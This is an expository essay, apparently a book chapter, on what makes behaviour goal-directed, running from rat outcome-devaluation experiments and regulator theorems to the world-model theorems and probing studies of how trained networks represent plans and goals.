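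Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published two experiments in 1981 that separated them. Hungry rats could earn one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever, while another kind arrived regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats pellets without the lever, and followed one kind with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. Some rats came to dislike the pellets they had earned, and the others came to dislike the free ones. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing delivered no pellets.

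The rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that disliked the free ones. Both groups had learned to press in the same way, and both had been sick, so neither the training nor the sickness can explain the difference. The final test had to withhold food, because if pressing had delivered the spoiled pellets, the rats could have found pressing unpleasant and gradually stopped, as Thorndike's theory would predict. The rats had never pressed the lever and received food they disliked, so they apparently combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

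Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*, and they classify an action as goal-directed, rather than habitual, if it is sensitive to the procedure. The reasoning is the same as when we overwrote the number in machine B. The experimenters change the value of the supposed goal, leave the lever and the training alone, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, something in the rat must stand for the food and affect the pressing.

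### What else could make the rats stop

The rats might have pressed less because they had come to dislike the lever itself. Rats that have often seen a lever just before eating may come to associate it with the food, so that when the food becomes unattractive, the lever does too, and they avoid it. Such rats would press less without having learned what pressing does. To test this, Dickinson and colleagues (1996) trained rats to push a single pole left for one food and right for another. When the experimenters made one of the foods less attractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. A dislike of the pole can't explain this result, because the pole was the same for both movements.

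Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the thought of the food simply triggers the movement. Perhaps being in the chamber reminds the rat of the pellets, and that reminder sets off pressing, while a reminder of something nasty does not. The rat would still represent the food, but it would not work out that pressing is a way to get the food.

A rat could also store an estimate of how often each action ends in each outcome, without storing any of the steps between them. This rat would pass the devaluation test, since it could look up what pressing leads to and check what that is now worth. It would do badly if the outcomes kept their value but the route to them changed. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjust better when rewards change than when the links between situations change. So passing the test is evidence that a system represents the outcome, but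 not that it has a detailed plan for reaching it. Block's table could pass any particular version of the test without representing anything, if its makers had thought to include that version.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a rat that keeps pressing may represent the food but be wrong about how much it would like it. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that rats made sick once after eating a food kept pressing for it as much as before, unless they had tasted it again in the meantime. The illness seems to have already changed how they would react to the food, but they had to eat some to find this out.

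The rat's goal may also be broader than the experimenter supposes. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as an order of preference among patterns of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A hungry rat, for example, prefers patterns that tend to end in food. They propose that an animal groups whatever makes no difference to its current goal, as someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same. If a rat had grouped both kinds of pellet as food, spoiling one kind might barely affect its pressing, even though it was still pressing in order to eat. The devaluation test also assumes that what an animal knows about an outcome is separate from what the outcome is worth to it. The theory raises a doubt about this, because Amir and colleagues think that an animal's goal shapes how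 it represents the world in the first place.

### Habits in rats and people

Adams reported in 1982 that the amount of practice matters. He let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing and others 500, and then made the pellets aversive. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than rats whose pellets were still good, but those with 500 pressed about as much. Pressing at first depended on the value of the pellets, but with more practice it had apparently become a habit. This resembles Cudworth's musician, whose skill outlasted the thinking that went into it, though Adams could show by experiment that the thinking no longer affected the action.

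Extra practice does not always have this effect, even in rats. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats that practised two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, whereas rats with one action and one food did not. Having to choose between outcomes seems to keep the rats' actions dependent on the value of those outcomes.

The effect has been very hard to find in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for one day pressed less for a snack once they had eaten their fill of it, while people who had practised for three days kept pressing. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) then described five attempts to produce habits by overtraining, none of which made people less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. Two used tasks in which people pressed keys to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task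 in which people collected rewards that sometimes later became worthless, and two tried to repeat Tricomi's experiment. A joint study by four laboratories (Eva Pool and colleagues, 2022) also found no overall effect of more practice.

People do have habits, since most of us have at some time driven towards the office on a day off. These habits may not show in a laboratory because people there are paying attention, especially when an experimenter has just told them that something is no longer worth having. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found evidence for this by limiting the time to think. People spent several days learning which key to press for each of several symbols, and then learned that some of the keys had changed. When they had plenty of time, they pressed the new key. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old one. A few tenths of a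 second could determine whether the same person, looking at the same symbol, acted on the current goal or on the old habit.

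## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

Watt's governor keeps an engine near a particular speed, though none of the governor's moving parts represents that speed. A governor might still have to contain information about the engine. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Their results differ a great deal, mainly because they define "good" and "model" differently.

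### The good regulator theorem

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that designing a complex regulator requires making a model, which they said engineers had treated as just one option. They argued that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with its system, meaning that the two share a structure. In the abstract, they add that a brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

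In this theorem, a successful regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot, and an unregulated room will be at 10, 20 or 30 degrees respectively. The entropy of the room's temperature is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A regulator that heats the room in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools it in hot weather keeps it at 20 degrees, reducing the entropy to zero. The "model" is the list that pairs each kind of weather with a response.

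Suppose that in mild weather the room stays at 20 degrees whether the regulator opens a window or does nothing. A regulator that tosses a coin in mild weather to choose between the two keeps the room just as steady, but the weather no longer determines its response. Conant and Ashby's theorem excludes such regulators as needlessly complex. The mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth criticised the proof in blog posts in 2016 and 2021. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof shows that some good regulators are models, whereas the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims this of every good regulator.

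A bigger problem is that the word "model" means very little here. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, citing Wentworth, that the regulator's response may be the same in every state. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the simplest successful regulator never does anything, and this constant inaction would count as its model of the weather.

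The outcome also does not have to be one that anybody wants. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that measuring success by entropy can reward outcomes that are merely predictable. A heater that held the room at exactly 45 degrees would be perfectly successful by this measure.

### The internal model principle

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more precise result in 1976, the *internal model principle*. According to this principle, a controller that completely eliminates error for every disturbance of a given kind, such as every constant load on an engine, must contain a working copy of the process that generates those disturbances. Likewise, a controller that exactly follows a changing target must contain a working copy of the process that generates the target.

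According to Ruffini, the classical version of the principle assumes that the controlled machine and the source of the disturbances both obey linear equations that don't change over time. It also requires the controller to keep working if the machine differs slightly from its description. Engineers have extended the principle to many nonlinear systems, but only under further conditions.

The governor shows why the copy is needed. It lets the engine run slightly slow while an extra loom is connected, because only that error holds the valve further open. An engineer could add a device that keeps a running total of the error and opens the valve in proportion to it. The total grows while the engine is slow. Once the engine returns to the right speed, the total stops changing and keeps holding the valve open with no error.

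This running total is a copy of the load in a modest sense, because the load is constant and the total also stays constant when there is no error to add. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, like waves rocking a ship, a controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency. In both cases the principle requires a model of the disturbance, not of the engine or the ship.

An ordinary thermostat that just switches a heater on and off has no running total, and the room's temperature keeps drifting a little above and below the chosen one. The principle covers only perfect regulation, so the thermostat is not a counterexample. But most people are content with a room that is nearly right, and the principle doesn't establish what a controller must contain to achieve that.

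### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues require only that a regulator keep things acceptable. The *good set* contains all the acceptable joint states of the regulator and its environment. In their example, a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, so the good set contains every state in which the temperature is in that range. But a thermostat may fail from some starting states, even acceptable ones. They therefore define a *regulating set* as a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. A regulator is good if it has at least one regulating set.

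We can work this out for a simple thermostat. Suppose that the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. After each minute the thermostat reads the new temperature. It turns the heater off at 23 degrees or above and on at 21 or below, and at 22 it leaves the heater as it was. Starting with the heater on and the room at 21, the system goes through four states and then repeats them:

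| Heater | Temperature now | Temperature a minute later | Heater then |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 21 | 22 | on |
| on | 22 | 23 | off |
| off | 23 | 22 | off |
| off | 22 | 21 | on |

These four states form a regulating set. The largest regulating set contains 12 of the 14 states in the good set. It leaves out the state with the heater on at 25 degrees, because the room then reaches 26, and the state with the heater off at 19, because the room then falls to 18.

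An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat by listing the temperatures that occur with each heater setting. In the small regulating set, "on" occurs with 21 and 22 degrees, so the observer says that a thermostat set to "on" believes the room is at 21 or 22. The observer interprets "off" as the belief that the room is at 22 or 23.

The beliefs must also change sensibly. Somebody who thought the room was at 21 or 22 degrees, and then heated it for a minute, would expect 22 or 23. If the thermometer then read 23, she would conclude that it was 23. The thermostat switches off at this point, and its new belief is "22 or 23", which is less exact than her conclusion but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way. Both of the thermostat's beliefs imply that the temperature is between 19 and 25 degrees, so the observer can say the thermostat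 always believes its goal is met.

Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its environment that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The theorem assumes that the agent and environment change in discrete steps and without randomness. It doesn't assume linear equations, perfect control, a simple regulator or an agent that can observe its whole environment. It also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature, though the beliefs are still about the animal's surroundings.

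The proof is short because the beliefs are just another description of the regulating set. They change consistently if the system never leaves that set, and they imply that the goal is met if that set lies inside the good set.

Beliefs obtained so easily may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so one belief that never changes. They contrast it with a detective whose beliefs narrow as she finds clues and questions witnesses. They accept that the theorem attributes a model to both, and conclude that models can be more or less trivial. This is how they explain machines that seem to work without a model, such as Brooks's robots. The thermostat has only two states, so its model is much closer to the doorstop's than to the detective's.

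The observer also has many interpretations to choose from. With the largest regulating set, "on" means "between 19 and 24 degrees" instead of "21 or 22", and this reading is equally consistent. If the thermostat would also work in a house that cools more slowly, the observer can attribute to it a model of that house instead of the real one. The thermostat therefore "has" a model of every house in which it would work, although its makers knew nothing about any of those houses.

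The observer chooses the goal too. The same thermostat is a good regulator for any range that includes 21 to 23 degrees, such as "19 to 25" or "below 40". Virgo and colleagues present all this as a version of Dennett's intentional stance. The theorem does not supply the goal, which they say may come from a designer's specification or from a biologist's hypothesis about what an organism evolved to do.

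### Regulation as compression

Ruffini looks for signs of a model in the record of what a regulated system does. He measures a record's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A thousand zeros need only a short program, while a thousand random digits need one about as long as the digits. A regulator is good, in his sense, if the record is simpler with the regulator on than with it off, and he writes Δ for the difference in bits.

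His definition of a model also relies on program length. Suppose the shortest program for the world takes 500 bits, the shortest for the regulator takes 200, and the shortest for both together takes 650. The two then share 50 bits, which he writes as *M*. The regulator contains a model of the world if *M* is greater than zero, even if it has no working copy of anything. By this standard, an ordinary thermostat contains a model, because its rule reflects, for example, that heating raises the temperature and that rooms warm up slowly.

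The main theorem concerns what to infer from a simple record. An observer can consider every pair of a world and a regulator that could have produced the record. Before seeing it, she halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its program. After seeing it, her probability for any pair is at most *C* × 2^(*M* − Δ), where *M* is the number of bits the world and regulator share and *C* is a constant that depends on the programming language. If Δ is 20 bits, a pair that shares only 5 bits has a probability of at most *C* × 2⁻¹⁵, or about *C*/33,000.

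This limit applies to each pair separately. Pairs that share very little could be so numerous that their combined probability is large even though each one's is small, so Ruffini's inference that the combined probability is also small does not follow from the limit alone. Measuring Δ is also difficult, because no program can calculate the exact complexity of every record. Ruffini suggests using ordinary file compressors, but these give only upper limits, and the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true Δ.

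A record can also be simple because the regulator is faulty. Suppose the record is the thermometer's output and the regulator cuts the thermometer's wire. The record becomes a string of zeros, and Δ may be large even though the regulator contains almost no information about the room. The theorem permits this because it concerns only what is likely given the records alone, and an engineer who can see the cut wire has better evidence.

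Ruffini also proves that a good regulator behaves as if its objective were to make the record simple, but he stresses that it need not calculate complexity or solve any such problem. This apparent objective follows from how he scores regulators, and it would be the same whatever the regulator's makers wanted.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A thermostat does one job, but Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must contain if it can do many. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that a system uses to turn what it has observed into an action. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as an input, so the same robot may go right when told to reach cell 5 of a corridor and left when told to reach cell 2.

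A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. Its depth is then the length of the longest alternative.

The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

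A *world model* here is information that suffices to predict what the environment will do after each action. It consists of an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability *P* that a given state will come next. The theorem says that anyone who knows the agent's policy can work out each of these probabilities with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.071 when δ is 0 and at most 0.10 when δ is 0.5. At depth 2, the limit is 0.71 even for a perfect agent, which is uninformative because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. The limit is also weak for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 101 may be wrong by 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore have no information about some unlikely accident.

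The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to see which state it is in, have at least two possible actions, and not act at random. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

### Finding the model by asking either-or questions

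The proof is a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose that a corridor has a slippery patch, so that a robot stepping right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability *P* and otherwise stays where it is. A researcher who wants to find *P* gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Step right first. Then try the step from cell 3 fifty times, and reach cell 4 *at most k* times.
- Step left first. Then try the step from cell 3 fifty times, and reach cell 4 *more than k* times.

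The robot can take any amount of time to return to cell 3 between tries. Its first step shows which alternative it has chosen, so the researcher doesn't need to watch the rest.

If *k* is 0, a good robot will choose "more than *k*", and if *k* is 50, it will choose "at most *k*". The researcher raises *k* one at a time and notes where the robot switches. A perfect robot switches when "at most *k*" becomes the better bet, near the typical number of successes. If it switches at 35, then *P* is about 35/50, or 0.7. The goal has a depth of 101 because each of the fifty tries has two subgoals, getting to cell 3 and seeing what happens next, and the first step adds one more.

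An imperfect robot may change its choice too early or too late, but not by much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can sometimes pick an alternative that is half as likely to succeed as the other. It can't choose "at most 10" when about 35 successes are likely, because that alternative would almost certainly fail. The researcher recovers the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

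Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. But these agents planned with an explicit world model learned while wandering, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not what happens when an agent is built without one.

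### What it means for a policy to contain a model

The theorem also covers agents built without an explicit model, but its conclusion about them is weaker than the title *General agents contain world models* may suggest. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but have not shown that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

Block's enormous table of answers shows how large this gap can be. Suppose somebody with perfect knowledge of the corridor wrote down the best action for every possible goal and history, and a robot looked up each move in that table. The robot would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so a researcher could recover *P* from its choices. But the table need not contain the number 0.7, and the robot never calculates with it. A real agent with these abilities must store the information more compactly than a table does. It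 may well use a world model to do so, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

The theorem also requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent concerned only with what happens immediately after its next action need not have a world model. Suppose a robot wants to be in the garden at the next step and can try either of two doors. It should choose the first door whether the doors open with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. The robot needs to know only which door is more likely to open, not the probabilities themselves. Its choices place no limits on those probabilities, because no other choices would do better in a world where both doors always had the same chance of opening, whatever that chance was.

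A thermostat is exempt from the theorem for a similar reason. It never has to compare long sequences of events, and nobody gives it new goals. So Brooks was right that a machine can do a fixed job without a world model. The theorem applies only to the broader ambition of building generally capable agents without one.

### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, that the agent acts deterministically and that it observes its whole environment. Both seemed likely to matter in practice, because many real agents act partly at random and few can see everything around them.

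For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet nothing could be learned from its answers. Below that rate, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough. However, the recovered model is less accurate. For a goal depth of 101, a *P* of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.25, the largest possible error rises from about 0.08 to 0.14.

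The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. It works because the goals have no time limit. After choosing an alternative, a lost robot can wander at random until it happens to reach cell 3 and step right, and keep doing this until it has made all fifty tries. It needs to know the probabilities only for its first choice. It may even achieve the goal without detecting that it has.

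Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of what is really happening. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to it, the agent can do perfectly well with no information about the world. Penalising slow agents might also make the result false. However, he weakened another assumption by showing that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough. The original proof combines a vast number of sequences, because 35 successes in 50 tries can occur in so many orders.

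### Where the goal comes from

All these results concern a model of the environment or of the disturbances in it. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two related problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method derives the world model from the policy and the goal, so whoever uses it has to supply the goal. They also note that even a perfect policy may not fully reveal the goal unless one observes the agent in several environments.

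A goal-conditioned agent must respond to the goal it receives, and on a liberal view, this means it represents that goal while acting on it. But the goal is whatever somebody entered, which may differ from what the designers meant. The theorem has no term for the designers' intention. Neither does Virgo and colleagues' theorem, since an observer chooses the good set and can choose a different one for the same thermostat.

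If the designers are part of the environment, an accurate world model would have to cover their behaviour, such as how often they come to rescue a robot with a flat battery. This could reveal a good deal about what they want, but the agent could use that information to pursue any goal. An agent given machine B's goal, "be in cell 5", may have an excellent model of the corridor, the dock's movements and its designers' annoyance, and still go to cell 5 when the dock is in cell 1.

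## Do trained networks represent the goals they pursue?

Machine B's designers stored the number 5 in a register, so anyone could find its goal by looking there. Nobody writes a goal into a trained neural network this way. Instead, training adjusts the network's *weights*, a large collection of numbers, until its outputs score well. The trained network may pursue a goal very competently, but its makers can't look up what that goal is. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring how well a supposed goal predicts the network's choices, and by searching for the goal among the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while working on a particular input.

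### Scoring choices against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement. It defines a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it is trying to get that thing.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who knew nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of 0.5, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. An observer who supposed that the mouse wanted cheese but sometimes missed it could give the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. The logarithm of the probability she gave to the mouse's actual choice would then average 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's score is the improvement, 0.19. A mouse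 that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score zero.

The score depends on how hard the goal is as well as on how well the system does. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching a target area in a small grid, then repeated the calculation as they enlarged the area. The score fell as the area grew, even though every policy was the best possible, because more ways of moving would have reached it. Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it.

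The measure would also give 0.69 to a mouse that always ran away from the cheese, unless we gave its score a negative sign, an option MacDermott and colleagues mention. They also point out that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for producing its own actions. Machine A, for example, is perfectly directed towards moving right. The score is informative only if we choose the candidate goals sensibly and observe the system in enough different situations. Machines A, B and C made the same moves in training, so on those runs they would all get the same score for any given goal.

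A low score may also mean only that a system lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained some error. Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the model would reach 17 if it used all its skill but actually reaches 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated the 17 by testing the model separately on measuring single blocks, then simulating towers built with errors of that size.

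They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. Most did not use their full abilities, measuring each block fewer times when they had to build a tower than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measuring skill allowed.

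These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Companies may also train models to keep their answers short, so a low score could come from balancing that goal against building the tower, as well as from pursuing the tower weakly. A high score doesn't show that anything inside the system represents the goal, since Block's enormous table of answers could score perfectly on both measures.

### What a probe can and cannot find

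A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. Suppose we fitted machine A with a light sensor that recorded the beacon's position in a memory that nothing else in the machine read. A probe could learn to read the dock's position perfectly from that memory, and A would still drive right every time.

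A powerful probe can also compute an answer that the network never computed. If the activations contain only a copy of a maze, a powerful enough probe could solve the maze itself. To guard against this, researchers keep their probes small and compare them with probes given only the original input.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when probes can read many different descriptions of a situation from the same activations, their success doesn't show which one the network uses. In the board game Othello, for instance, one description records whether a piece is black or white, while another records whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.

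Intervening helps with all three problems. The researcher overwrites the activations that supposedly carry the information, as we overwrote machine B's 5, and watches what the network does.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned to play by trial and error. They did not give it an explicit world model or a procedure for planning, yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

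Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside such a network. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe used those numbers to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own steps. Both did much better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five time steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

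They then built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The researchers added the pattern of activations that meant "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the method worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random patterns of similar size worked on average in 28 to 34 per cent of the walking puzzles and 4 to 32 per cent of the box puzzles. Results with random patterns varied widely, so these averages are a rough baseline, but most of the gaps are large.

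*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plan in another network of this kind can be read without probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous moment reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent. When the researchers altered the channels for box and agent movements to indicate a different action, the agent took that action 88 per cent of the time.

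Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network makes its plans. Some of its weights extend a path by one square, so that "push right" on one square leads to "push right" on the next. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. The researchers used this knowledge to make a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 puzzle, by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

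This is strong evidence that the networks represent plans. The one gap in Bush and colleagues' case was their evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans, which consisted mainly of selected examples of it abandoning a bad route. The erasing of blocked paths provides a mechanism for this evaluation. But these networks' layout matches the board square by square, which makes plans unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

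### Accurate orbits from the wrong laws

Other networks succeed without representing anything so unified. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict planets' paths, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A network that relied on Newton's mechanics should have been able to predict the other forces from these examples. Instead, this network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed from one set of data to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model".

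They used a similar method on Othello. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should treat those sequences alike. To test this, the researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. The network tended to group positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed.

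In 2023, however, Kenneth Li and colleagues had found a representation of the board in an Othello network and shown that it affected the network's predictions. Both results can be true, because a network might use the board to choose the next move and still rely on something cruder when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues' method tests what a network does with further training, which is only indirect evidence of how it did the original task. Predicting orbits also doesn't require calculating forces. Johannes Kepler did it with ellipses before Newton was born. The orbit experiment shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned a general theory of the world, but the network could still represent where the planets are.

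Local rules can amount to planning when they work together to find a route to a goal. In Sokoban, each weight that extends a path responds only to neighbouring squares, but together these weights find a route from a box to a target. The orbit network's rules, by contrast, don't combine into a single law.

### A language model finds its way across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. They asked it to move a marker across a grid to a goal square by the shortest route. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

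On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its steps were the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. The share fell from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, whereas reflecting Machine A's corridor would have made it fail.

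The model did less well at ignoring a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, it collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

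Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions they gave the model may have contributed, because these explained how keys open doors even when the grid had no door. Measuring only success would have missed the effect in the grids with no door, because the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs.

They trained probes to identify the contents of each grid cell from the model's activations just before it began to write out its reasoning. The best probe, a small neural network, identified around 70 per cent of cells correctly, and 75.7 per cent on grids 11 cells wide. On average, it placed the marker and the goal within two steps of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it located walls imprecisely. A simpler probe, which could only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, identified 39.1 per cent of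 cells correctly on the grids 11 cells wide.

Arghal and colleagues infer from this difference that the model stores the map in a complicated, non-linear form. But the simple probe received the activations and a cell's coordinates as separate inputs and could only add them. It could not compare the coordinates with a position stored in the activations, so it would probably have done badly however the model stored its map.

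Next they compared the model's steps with the maps they had decoded. On average, 82.5 per cent of steps were the best ones on the decoded map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one, which suggests that some of the model's errors came from representing the grid incorrectly. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible steps are often equally good in open space. At every grid size, the real grid predicted the model's steps better than the decoded map did. The real grid was still in the model's prompt, so the model did not have to depend on the map that the probe found.

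After the model had finished its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next step rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Longer plans were hard to find both before and after the reasoning. Before it, the second probe predicted the first five steps correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1 per cent, but a probe could beat that by guessing that the marker will keep heading in roughly the same direction.

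Finally, the researchers tested whether changing the model's activations would change its behaviour. They ran the model on two grids that differed in the position of the marker or the goal, and therefore in the best step, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen step in 456 attempts, but copying every layer at once did, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. However, replacing everything the model has computed about one grid with what it computed about another is much like showing it the other grid, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open problem.

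### The mouse in a maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard object to both methods because each assumes that we can list a system's possible goals and distinguish them sharply. They imagine a mouse searching for cheese in a maze that contains none, where aimless wandering does as well as a determined search, as in their maze with the black hole. They argue that the behavioural definition, unless qualified, makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

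MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure gives a system a score of zero for any goal its choices can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does. They treat the score as evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter can test whether the mouse is looking for cheese by putting some in the maze. Similarly, putting a mouse in the empty mousehole can test what Scheffler's cat is after.

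The number of possible goals is harder to deal with, because every extra condition creates another goal. Wanting to win a tennis match in under an hour, for example, is different from just wanting to win. Researchers can reply that they need to separate only the goals whose differences matter to them, as moving the dock did in the corridor, but someone has to think of those differences first. MacDermott and colleagues admit that a system's score can be misleadingly low if it pursues something nobody thought to measure.

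Other agents complicate matters further. If two mice compete for the cheese and each watches the other, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations for such cases grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on single agents in small grids, so their tests don't answer this objection for systems that work among people.

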